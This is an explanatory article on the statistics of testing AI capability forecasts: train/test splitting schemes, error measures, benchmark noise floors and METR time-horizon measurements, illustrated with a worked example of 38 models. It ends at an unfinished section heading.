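# Evaluating AI capability forecasts with small, noisy benchmark sets

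## Forecasts, benchmark sets and ways of splitting them

A capability forecast is a prediction of how well an AI system will perform, usually given as a score on a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a score of 60 means the system got 60 per cent of the tasks right. To test their forecasts, researchers hide some of the scores they already have, predict them from the rest and measure the errors.

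Capability forecasts are hard to evaluate because there are few cases to test them on. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, find it worrying that more than half of the most popular datasets on OpenML, a public repository for machine learning, hold fewer than 1,000 samples. Collections of leading language models (AI systems that read and write text) are far smaller. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) covers 34 models from 10 labs, or 23 without near-duplicates. Researchers can't collect more at will, because only a few models are at the frontier at any time.

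The example used throughout has 38 language models with one benchmark score each. The forecasting method is trained (fitted) on 30 of the models and tested on the other 8. The number 38 comes from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), which tested six forecasting methods on that many models. The scores are invented. They come from a population with an average of 50 points and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10, so the variance (the standard deviation squared) is 100.

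### Fitted methods and stated judgements

A forecasting method turns past data into forecasts, and anyone who runs it on the same data should get the same numbers. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23.3 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs. They fitted a statistical model in which two numbers per AI model largely determine all of its scores. When they hid some of the known scores and predicted them, half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the actual scores.

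A forecaster is a person or an AI system that makes forecasts by judgement. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026), the forecaster is a language model that receives the name of an AI system and estimates how often that system will succeed on a benchmark, before the system has answered any questions. These estimates put 77 to 80 per cent of the pairs of systems on a benchmark in the right order, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

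Random splitting suits tests of forecasting methods, because a researcher can refit a curve on any 30 of the 38 models without the other 8 influencing the result. A person who has read all 38 scores cannot reliably ignore 8 of them, and a language model with the scores in its training data has much the same problem. Forecasters therefore need to be tested on questions whose answers they have not seen. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) approximates this by posing questions as of a past date and limiting the AI agents' searches to material published before then. The outcomes of any fixed set of questions still end up in the training data of later models, so the questions need to be replaced regularly.

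### Measuring a miss

A loss function measures how bad a forecast's miss was. For scores, the usual loss is the squared error. If the forecast is 53 and the model scores 66, the miss is 13 points and the loss is 169. Squaring gives large misses heavy weight, so this one counts as much as 169 misses of one point. The mean squared error is the average loss over the test set. Its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is measured in score points.

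An RMSE of 8 points could be good or poor, depending on how widely the scores vary. Forecasts are therefore compared with a baseline, a simple forecast that a method must beat. The baseline can be the last known value, a linear trend or, as here, the mean of the training scores. In the table below, the 30 training scores average exactly 50, so the baseline forecast is 50 for every test model.

| Test model | Score | Baseline forecast | Squared error | Method's forecast | Squared error |
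|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 50 | 144 | 52 | 196 |
| B | 44 | 50 | 36 | 47 | 9 |
| C | 47 | 50 | 9 | 51 | 16 |
| D | 49 | 50 | 1 | 48 | 1 |
| E | 52 | 50 | 4 | 53 | 1 |
| F | 55 | 50 | 25 | 49 | 36 |
| G | 61 | 50 | 121 | 52 | 81 |
| H | 66 | 50 | 256 | 53 | 169 |
| Mean | 51.5 | | 74.5 | | 63.6 |

The RMSE is 8.6 points for the baseline and 8.0 for the method. R-squared expresses the comparison as a share:

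R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the method) / (mean squared error of the mean-only baseline) = 1 − 63.6/74.5 = 0.15.

R-squared is the share of the baseline's squared error that a method removes, so a value of 0.15 means the method has removed 15 per cent of it. When the method and baseline are scored on the same cases used to fit them, R-squared normally lies between 0 and 1. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023) point out in *The out-of-sample R^2* that it has no lower limit on new cases. A negative value means that the plain mean would have done better. A skill score uses the same formula with whatever error measure and baseline the evaluator prefers.

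The modest R-squared of 0.15 is due entirely to model H. Without that model, each column of squared errors adds up to 340, so R-squared is exactly zero.

The standard error measures this fragility. It is the typical amount by which an average would change in a new sample of the same size, and for independent cases it equals the standard deviation of the individual values divided by the square root of their number. The method's eight squared errors have a mean of 64 and a standard deviation of 78, so the standard error of the mean is 78/√8, or about 28. Comparing the two forecasts model by model is more precise, because an unusual model such as H increases the error of both. The differences in squared error average 10.9 in the method's favour, with a standard error of 14.5, so the average is still less than one standard error from zero.

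People plan around a forecast's error as well as the forecast itself. Pimpale and colleagues want to know when AI systems will reach critical capability thresholds, so that society can prepare. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores 70 on a test of dangerous skills, and the forecast for its next model is 60. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with an RMSE of 10, the chance of crossing the threshold is about 16 per cent, but an evaluator who thought the RMSE was 5 would put it at about 2 per cent. An honest estimate of the uncertainty can also be very wide. In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues expected AI agents to match the expert standard on RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, around December 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

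### Whose error, and how good an estimate of it

"Prediction error" can mean the error of one fitted predictor or the average error of the method that produced it. Suppose the 30 training scores had averaged 53 although the population average is 50. The predictor would then forecast 53 for every new model, with an expected squared error of 100 + 3² = 109. Averaged over all possible training sets of 30, the expected squared error is 100 + 100/30 = 103.3, the variance of the scores plus the variance of the training mean. Hawinkel and colleagues derive this sum for a training set of any size.

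The 109 matters to a ministry about to rely on one particular curve, while the average, 103.3, matters to someone who wants to know whether fitting such curves is good practice. The standard tools mostly estimate the average. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved that, for linear regression by ordinary least squares, cross-validation (repeated splitting, explained below) estimates the average error of the method more closely than it estimates the error of the predictor at hand. For given inputs and bell-shaped noise of constant size, the estimate is statistically independent of how good that particular predictor is. They found the same for single splits and for the bootstrap. Their proof covers only the linear case, but the example shows the reason: no one can tell from a sample of scores alone that the whole sample is three points too high.

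An estimate of a method's error can itself be wrong, through bias and variance. Its bias is the average gap between the estimate and the quantity it should match, over many fresh datasets and splits. Its variance measures how widely it scatters around its own average. Suppose the true value is 103 and four research groups, each with its own 38 models, get estimates of 88, 103, 108 and 125. If these were the only possible estimates and were equally likely, the average would be 106, the bias +3 and the variance 174.5 (a standard deviation of about 13). A positive bias here is pessimistic, since it makes the method look worse than it is. The scatter is a much larger problem than the bias in this example, and a group that sees only its own 88 or 125 can't tell that its estimate is far off.

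Statisticians also use "bias" and "variance" to describe the predictor itself, which causes confusion. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) keeps the two uses apart. At any given input, the expected squared error of a predictor is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. For the mean of 30 scores, that sum is 100 + 0 + 3.3. For a predictor that forecasts 45 for every model, whatever the data, it is 100 + 25 + 0. From here on, "bias" and "variance" refer to the error estimate unless the text says otherwise.

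### Ways of splitting 38 models

A single hold-out split is the simplest scheme. The researcher sets aside 8 of the 38 models, fits the method on the other 30 and computes the loss on the 8. The result depends on which of the 48,903,492 possible sets of 8 is chosen.

Repeated random splitting, also called Monte Carlo cross-validation, uses many random splits instead of one and averages the errors. Over 100 splits, a model lands in the test set 21 times on average, but it is normal for one model to land there 14 times and another 28. Some models therefore count twice as much as others in the final figure, purely by chance. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) traces part of the estimate's variance to this unevenness.

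In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the models into k parts, or folds, and tests on each fold in turn after fitting on the others, so every model is a test case exactly once. Dividing the 38 models into five folds gives folds of 8, 8, 8, 7 and 7 models, so each training set has 30 or 31, close to the original split. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme case, with 38 folds of one model each.

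The schemes leave different amounts of data for fitting, which produces a calculable bias. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) shows that, for independent cases, the expected value of the estimate depends only on the size of the training sets. For the mean-only forecast, this expected value is 100 × (1 + 1/n) with n training models. It is 105.3 with half the models, 103.3 with 30 and 102.7 with 37, compared with a true value of 102.6 for a mean of all 38. Going from a 30/8 split to leave-one-out therefore reduces the bias by less than one point. Methods with many adjustable parameters lose more accuracy when they have fewer models to learn from.

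The bootstrap draws models with replacement, so 38 draws from the 38 models pick some more than once and others never. On average, about 24 different models are used for fitting, and the remaining 14 form the test set. The error on the left-out models is too high because fewer different models are used for fitting, while the error on the models that were used is too low. A common correction, the .632 bootstrap, adds 0.632 times the left-out error to 0.368 times the error of a method fitted to all the data and scored on the same data. For the mean-only forecast, these two errors average 105.3 and 97.4 before weighting, and the combined estimate is 102.4, very close to the true 102.6. The correction will not always be this accurate. Arlot and Celisse call the theoretical case for it weak and its support purely empirical.

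None of these schemes takes dates into account. A random split can put models from 2026 in the training set and a model from 2024 in the test set, so the method is filling gaps in a known record rather than forecasting. A backtest fits the method only on data from before some past date and scores it on later data. The researcher can make a single cut, training on the 30 oldest models and testing on the 8 newest, or use an expanding window, in which the cut moves forward and the training set grows.

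| Scheme | Number of fits | Models in training | Models in each test | Times each model is a test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single hold-out | 1 | 30 | 8 | 0 or 1 |
| 100 random splits | 100 | 30 | 8 | about 21, unevenly |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 5 | 30 or 31 | 8 or 7 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 38 | 37 | 1 | 1 |
| Bootstrap, 100 draws | 100 | about 24 different | about 14 | about 36, unevenly |
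| Backtest, single cut | 1 | oldest 30 | newest 8 | 0 or 1 |
| Backtest, expanding window | 3 | oldest 10, 20, 29 | next 10, 9, 9 | 0 for the oldest 10, otherwise 1 |

The backtest comes closest to real forecasting, but it leaves less data for fitting and testing. In the expanding window, the oldest ten models never serve as test cases, and the first fit uses only those ten. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, a guide to testing time-series forecasts, accept random cross-validation for short series under certain conditions, chiefly that the method predicts from a fixed number of past values and leaves no pattern over time in its errors. Splitting by date also sometimes makes little difference to the measured error. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 newly released models from older data, the median error was 4.8 points,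 compared with 4.6 for scores hidden at random. But they gave the method five of each new model's scores, and a forecaster looking a year ahead has none.

### When there is almost nothing to predict

An outcome is close to unpredictable when everything known in advance could explain only a small share of its variance. For a benchmark score, this would include the release date, the computing power used in training, scores on other benchmarks and expert opinion. The share is the highest possible R-squared, which a perfect method would reach with unlimited data to learn from. In the calculations below, it is 5 per cent.

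Raw benchmark scores are usually predictable. In the data of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, two factors explain over 90 per cent of the variation among models on the benchmarks they share. Much of this variation is easy to predict because a strong model tends to do well at nearly everything, and a sensible baseline already uses that fact. A new method has to explain what the baseline misses, which may well be close to unpredictable. In the limiting case of a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus pure noise, Hewamalage and colleagues note that the last value is the best possible forecast. Any method that appears to beat it has been lucky, but showing this takes a large dataset.

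Suppose that 5 of the 100 units of variance in the running example are predictable and 95 are noise. A perfect method has an expected squared error of 95, compared with 100 for forecasting the true average for every model, so the RMSE falls from 10 to 9.75 score points. A real method must also learn the relationship from its training data. By a standard approximation that Arlot and Celisse give, each parameter fitted by least squares raises the expected squared error by the noise variance divided by the number of training cases. Fitting the slope of a straight line to 30 models therefore adds 95/30, or about 3.2 units, which offsets most of the perfect method's 5-unit improvement.

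Even with perfect knowledge, the method would be hard to tell from a useless one in a test on 8 models. If scores follow a bell curve, its gain over the plain average has a mean of 5 units per model and a standard deviation of 44, which gives a standard error of 15.6 for 8 models. It would beat the average in about 62 per cent of such test sets. A useless method, whose forecasts differ from the average by just as much but are unrelated to the results, has an expected squared error of 105 and would beat the average in about 38 per cent. A win on 8 models therefore favours the useful method by odds of only 1.6 to 1. Testing on all 38 models would reduce the standard error to about 7, which is still larger than the expected gain. The test set would need about 310 models, eight times as many as the whole collection, for the expected gain to reach two standard errors.

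## Noise in the benchmark scores being predicted

Some of the unpredictable variance in a benchmark score comes from the measurement itself. Here, a model's true ability means the average score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar items (single questions or tasks), attempted many times under one fixed set-up. A measured score is true ability plus noise. Noise arises because a benchmark has a limited number of items and because a model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. Evaluators add more noise when they change the prompt, the benchmark version or the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps).

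### Few items and few runs

Suppose a model answers each item correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The score on one item is 0 or 1 and has variance p(1 − p). The average over n items has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of that is the binomial standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 50 per cent accuracy, a benchmark score has a standard error of 7.9 points on 40 items (√(0.25/40) = 0.079) and 2.2 points on 500. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. Many benchmarks for leading models are small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions AIME, with 15 competition mathematics problems, and MLE-bench, with 75 machine-learning contests. At 50 per cent accuracy, the standard errors would be 12.9 points on AIME and 5.8 on MLE-bench.

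Running the same items again removes only part of this error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of an item's score into the variance in difficulty between items and the average variance of the model's answers to the same item. If difficulty is spread evenly, from items the model never solves to items it always solves, the two parts are 1/12 and 1/6, which add up to the 1/4 used above. Averaging K answers to each item divides only the second part by K. With 40 items, averaging four answers to each reduces the standard error from 7.9 to 5.6 points, and unlimited answers would reduce it to 4.6, so getting below that requires more items.

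Repeating runs may reduce noise even less for agents on long software tasks. METR, a research non-profit, runs each model six times on every task. According to its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, two-thirds of the variance lies between tasks, and running 40 tasks with this split six times each instead of once reduces the standard error only from 7.9 to 6.7 points. An analyst who treated the 240 runs as independent would report a standard error of 3.2 points.

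Miller advises against trying to reduce noise by lowering a model's sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often it departs from its most likely output. In Miller's true-or-false example, a temperature of zero turns every item the model usually gets right into one it always gets right, and the variance between items rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run stays the same, but repeating the run can no longer reduce it.

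The choice of items counts as noise when forecasting programming ability in general, but not when forecasting the score on one fixed list of 40 items. For the fixed list, the remaining noise is the randomness of the answers, which is 6.5 points for a single run in Miller's evenly spread case.

### The noise floor

Let t be a model's true ability, e the noise, y = t + e the measured score and f the forecast. The squared error is

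(y − f)² = (t − f)² + 2(t − f)e + e².

If the noise averages zero and is unrelated to both the forecast and the ability, the middle term averages zero too. The expected squared error is then the forecast's squared error against true ability plus the variance of the noise. Even a perfect forecast of true ability would have an expected squared error equal to that variance, so the variance is the noise floor.

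A forecast that typically misses true ability by 3 points has an expected squared error of 9 + 62.5 = 71.5 on a 40-item benchmark, where the 62.5 comes from noise in the score. Its RMSE is 8.5 points, while a perfect forecast would have an RMSE of 7.9. On 500 items the two RMSEs are 3.7 and 2.2, so the difference in quality is much easier to see.

An evaluator who knows the noise variance could subtract it from the measured error, but the result is unreliable when there are few test models. With 8 test models and normally distributed errors, the mean squared error of 71.5 has a standard error of about 36. Subtracting the noise variance of 62.5 would leave 9 on average, but the result would be negative almost half the time.

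Developers who predict large models' scores from small models face the same limit. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) fitted scaling laws (curves that relate a model's size and training data to its performance) to small models and used them to predict how a 13-billion-parameter model would score on 30 tasks. They measured noise as the variation in the large model's scores over its last 30 checkpoints, the copies saved near the end of training. All the checkpoints were tested on the same items, so this noise adds to the error from having few items. It can be sizeable. A smaller model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a science test, ranged over 1.7 points across its final 30 checkpoints.

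Tasks with noisier scores also had larger forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.65. Part of that correlation may be an artefact, because Heineman and colleagues divided both the noise and the error by the task's score, which makes both look large on tasks where the model does poorly. Their argument about individual tasks is stronger. The forecasts missed by 2 to 3 per cent on four tasks with different amounts of noise. A miss of that size reflects the fitted curve when the noise is low, but it could be chance when the noise is high, as could an unusually small miss.

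Heineman and colleagues also tried to reduce the noise. Averaging the scores of several checkpoints of the small models improved the forecast on 20 of the 30 tasks. Replacing accuracy with a continuous measure, based on the probability the model gives to the correct answer, reduced the forecast error on 73 per cent of the benchmarks. The error fell from 38.6 to 5.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but rose from 7.6 to 27.8 per cent on SQuAD, a reading test. Even a good forecast of the continuous measure still has to be translated into a forecast of how many problems the model will solve.

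### The highest R-squared a forecast can reach

A perfect forecast of true ability has an expected squared error equal to the noise variance. Forecasting the average for every model has an expected squared error equal to the variance of true ability plus the noise variance. Putting both into the formula for R-squared gives its ceiling:

highest R² = 1 − (noise variance)/(true variance + noise variance) = (true variance)/(true variance + noise variance).

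If true ability has a standard deviation of 5 points across models and the benchmark has 40 items, the ceiling on R-squared is 25/(25 + 62.5) = 0.29, where 62.5 is the sampling variance of a score at 50% accuracy. A method with an R-squared of 0.25 on that benchmark would explain nearly all of the predictable variance.

| Items | Standard error at 50% accuracy | RMSE if the forecast misses true ability by 3 points | Highest R², true spread of 5 points | Highest R², true spread of 10 points |
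|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.9 | 8.5 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

In the running example, the measured scores of the 38 models have a variance of 100. If the scores came from a 40-item benchmark, noise would account for 62.5 of that variance and the ceiling would be about 0.38. With 500 items, the ceiling would be 0.95.

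These ceilings assume that each model's noise is independent of the others'. When all the models answer the same items, an unusually easy set raises every score without adding to the spread between models. If the item scores of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, half of the noise variance is shared, and the ceiling for 40 items and a true spread of 5 points rises from 0.29 to 25/(25 + 31.25) = 0.44.

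Many forecasting methods predict one benchmark score from another, and noise in the input score lowers the maximum R-squared further. If two benchmarks measured exactly the same ability, each with its own 40 items and a true spread of 5 points, noise in either score alone would limit R-squared to 0.29. Noise in both would limit it to 0.29 × 0.29 = 0.08, so one score would barely predict the other even though the underlying ability was perfectly predictable.

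The ceiling also depends on which models are in the test set. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, the five best coding models are within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. At about 80 per cent accuracy, each score has a binomial standard error of 1.8 points, so the differences among those five are mostly unpredictable. Scores across the paper's full set of models range from 17 to 81, and noise hardly matters over that range.

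### Items that come in groups

The binomial formula assumes independent items, but benchmark builders often write several questions about one passage or take many tasks from one software project. A model that misreads the passage can then fail all of its questions together. If the items come in groups of m, and the scores of two items from the same group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger than the binomial value by a factor called the design effect:

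design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Grouping makes no difference when ρ = 0, and each group carries only as much information as one item when ρ = 1. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points when allowing for the groups and 0.44 points when ignoring them, so the noise variance was about nine times what the simple formula gives.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much related problems add to the noise in a score by drawing many small test sets from larger collections. One collection, GSM-Symbolic, contains many variants of each of its school mathematics templates. For one small language model, the score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants from each of ten templates. The correlation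 between results on variants of the same template was about 0.74, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, and the 100 problems from ten templates are as informative as 13 independent ones.

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 real programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu used the public results of 129 AI systems on this benchmark. For 40 tasks chosen at random, the score had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, close to the 7.9 points the binomial formula predicts. For 40 tasks from two repositories, the standard deviation was 9.0 points, as large as for 26 tasks chosen at random. Results from ten of the systems were enough to predict the typical increase in standard deviation for the other 119 to within 3 per cent. An evaluator can therefore estimate a noise floor for a new model from old public results, although the increase varied considerably between systems.

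### Error bars on small benchmarks

Evaluators usually report a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range built to contain the true value in 95 per cent of repeated samples. The usual formula is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which an average of many independent values approximately follows a bell curve.

The recipe can fail on small benchmarks. A model that gets 39 of 40 items right has an interval from 92.7 to 102.3 per cent. A model that gets all 40 right has an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval is the single point 100. An analyst who calculated a noise floor from that standard error would conclude that there is no noise and that an R-squared of 1 is attainable. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 87.1 to 99.6 per cent for the first model and from 91.2 to 100 per cent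 for the second.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the usual method for computing confidence intervals on simulated benchmarks with known true success rates. With 100 independent items, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate 92.5 per cent of the time, and with fewer items they contained it less often. Miller recommends the method for benchmarks with many questions, so the two papers disagree mainly about small benchmarks.

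With 100 items, ignoring groups of related problems is a much bigger mistake than using the bell curve. In Qiu's test with ten templates, 95 per cent intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51 per cent of the time. The standard correction estimates the extra variance from the groups in the benchmark itself, but it needs many groups. Resampling whole templates raised coverage to 85 per cent. On SWE-bench Verified, resampling whole repositories gave coverage of 53 per cent with two repositories and zero with one, because a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ. Qiu got coverage of 93 to 98 per cent by widening the intervals with a correlation estimated from other data, but only 76 to 85 per cent when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

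Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian model that includes the groups, and in their simulations it was the only method with the right coverage at every size. They generated the data from the model that the Bayesian method assumes, which favours that method. In further simulations with mismatched assumptions, the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the usual ones.

### Changes in set-up and version

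Adding items to a benchmark does not remove the error that arises when evaluators change how they run the test. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* includes GPT-5.4 at two settings that differ only in how much computing the model may use to answer. The higher setting shifted its science score by 7.8 points relative to what its coding score would predict, which is about the standard error on a 40-item benchmark. A forecast that does not specify the setting is still subject to this error.

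Evaluators can also add to the error when they combine or rescale scores. When Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested a model under several settings, it keeps the highest score. This makes sense for measuring a model's best performance, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. With two equally good settings and independent noise, the excess averages 0.56 standard errors, or 4.5 points on 40 items. Epoch AI also corrects for faulty items. It puts the error rate in the three easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, at 43 per cent. It therefore divides those scores by 0.57 so that the highest possible score is 100, which also multiplies the noise by 1.75. Where a model has scores on both the old and the corrected version, Epoch AI uses only the corrected one.

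A forecasting method often has to learn from one version of a benchmark and predict scores on another. METR's time horizons are a well-documented example. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a human expert takes on tasks that METR expects the model to complete half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced version 1.0, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53, for a total of 228. It gives horizons on both versions for seven models, shown here in minutes with 95 per cent intervals.

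| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | +18% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
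| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

METR attributes most of the changes in its time horizon estimates to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Its switch to different evaluation software had a smaller effect. On the old tasks, the switch alone moved GPT-4o's time horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes. METR also found a statistically significant drop in success rates for two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3.

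Older models' horizons fell on the new version and newer models' horizons rose, so progress looks faster. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit of public evidence up to August 2026, fits a straight line to the logarithms of seven systems' old and new horizons. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, but the fitted slope is 1.206 (95 per cent interval 1.021 to 1.390). At that slope, a model with eight times another's horizon on the old version has about twelve times its horizon on the new one. A forecaster who correctly predicted the factor of eight on the old version would appear, on the new one, to have underestimated progress by a third.

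Seven systems give only a rough estimate of the slope. Costa calculates that a test on this link has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a departure from a slope of 1 only if the departure is at least about 25 per cent. Detecting a 10 per cent departure would take about 31 systems with the same noise and spread. Costa acknowledges that the fit also treats the old horizons as exact. Noise in them pulls the estimated slope towards zero. Based on METR's intervals, the pull would be about 6 per cent if the errors of the two versions were independent, but the versions share most of their tasks, so it is probably smaller.

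Costa's other link shows that the result can depend on the scale. The audit compares six systems on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. The slope is 1.31 in plain percentages, 1.98 on a logarithmic scale and 0.98 on the logit scale (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer). The logit scale suits percentages better because it stretches the ends of the range, where scores have little room to move. But MMLU-Pro also differs from MMLU in content and number of answer options, so no choice of scale makes the two tests equivalent.

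Missing data also limit forecasts in Costa's record. Only seven of its 62 systems have both a METR horizon and an estimate of the computing power used in training, so a method that predicts horizons from computing power has just those seven cases to learn from. None of the 35 systems with downloadable weights has a METR horizon.

### The noise in METR's horizons

METR's intervals can be used to estimate the minimum error to expect when forecasting a measured horizon. The version 1.1 interval for GPT-5, 117 to 480 minutes, spans about two doublings. If the logarithm of the horizon follows a bell curve, the standard deviation is about half a doubling. METR's doubling time for models since 2023 is 131 days on version 1.1, so even a perfect forecast of GPT-5's true horizon would typically miss the measured one by the equivalent of more than two months of progress.

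The new version narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 but could not measure the next generation of models precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. The noise floor for that model is nearly one doubling, or about four months of progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast a leading horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 contains that entire range, so the measurement could not show whether the model's true horizon was below, inside or above it. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,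 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported in November that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Most of the uncertainty in time horizon estimates comes from the choice of tasks. In a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) says this uncertainty is often a factor of two in each direction. Because the models all attempt the same tasks, they share part of this error. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) therefore describes comparisons between models as a bit more precise than the individual horizons. A forecast of how one model will compare with another on the same tasks thus has a lower noise floor.

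The published intervals leave out some other sources of error, including the choice of fitted curve. METR's March note reports that reasonable alternatives lower the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, replacing METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. They found that difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose as human time increased from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller improvement in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted held-out results better overall, with the clearest gains for horizons between 2 and 30 minutes.

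The human times are uncertain too. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons, which made the intervals 14 per cent wider. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, so this noise affects a forecast of the growth rate less than a forecast of a particular model's horizon.

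## How much a cross-validated error estimate varies

A measured forecast error can be far from the true one because the scores are noisy, and also because the estimate depends on which models are in the collection and how the researcher splits them. Another group with a different set of 38 models would get a different estimate for the same forecasting method, as would the first group with a new split.

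### Variance from the data and variance from the split

O'Connell and Speiser divide the variance of an error estimate into two parts. Sampling variance is how much the estimate would vary from one collection of models to another if it were averaged over all possible splits of each collection. Split noise is how much the estimate varies between splits of the same collection. Averaging over more splits shrinks the split noise towards zero but does not change the sampling variance, because the collection still has only 38 models.

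The mean-only forecast is simple enough for an exact calculation. If the scores follow a bell curve with a variance of 100, the average error over all possible 30/8 splits is always 31/30 times the sample variance of the 38 scores. The sampling variance of the estimated mean squared error is therefore

(31/30)² × 2 × 100²/37 = 577,

which is a standard deviation of 24.0. A single 30/8 split has a total variance of 2,689, so split noise makes up the other 2,112. The table gives standard deviations (SD) for several schemes.

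| Scheme | Average estimate | SD from the data | SD from the split | Total SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 30/8 split | 103.3 | 24.0 | 46.0 | 51.9 |
| 5 random splits | 103.3 | 24.0 | 20.6 | 31.6 |
| 20 random splits | 103.3 | 24.0 | 10.3 | 26.1 |
| 100 random splits | 103.3 | 24.0 | 4.6 | 24.5 |
| 2-fold | 105.3 | 24.5 | 11.0 | 26.8 |
| 5-fold | 103.3 | 24.0 | 4.0 | 24.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 102.7 | 23.9 | 0 | 23.9 |

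One run of 5-fold cross-validation is about as precise here as 140 random splits but needs only five fits. O'Connell and Speiser show that the largest source of split noise is that random splits use models unevenly, which k-fold avoids.

No scheme in the table reduces the total much below 24. Even with unlimited splits, the middle 95 per cent of groups would get estimates from 62 to 155, or RMSEs of 7.9 to 12.5 points. For the developer whose safety threshold is 10 points above the forecast, the estimated chance of crossing it would be 10 per cent with the lowest of these RMSEs and 21 per cent with the highest.

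Researchers who run many splits can easily mistake the spread between them for the uncertainty of the result. Suppose a group draws 100 random splits of the 38 models, and the errors have a standard deviation of 46. Dividing by √100 gives 4.6, but this only measures how much the average error would change if the group drew another 100 splits of the same models. The true standard error is 24.5. With 10,000 splits, the same calculation would give 0.5, while the true standard error would only fall to 24. The spread between repeated runs of 5-fold cross-validation has the same limitation.

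### The formula for random splits

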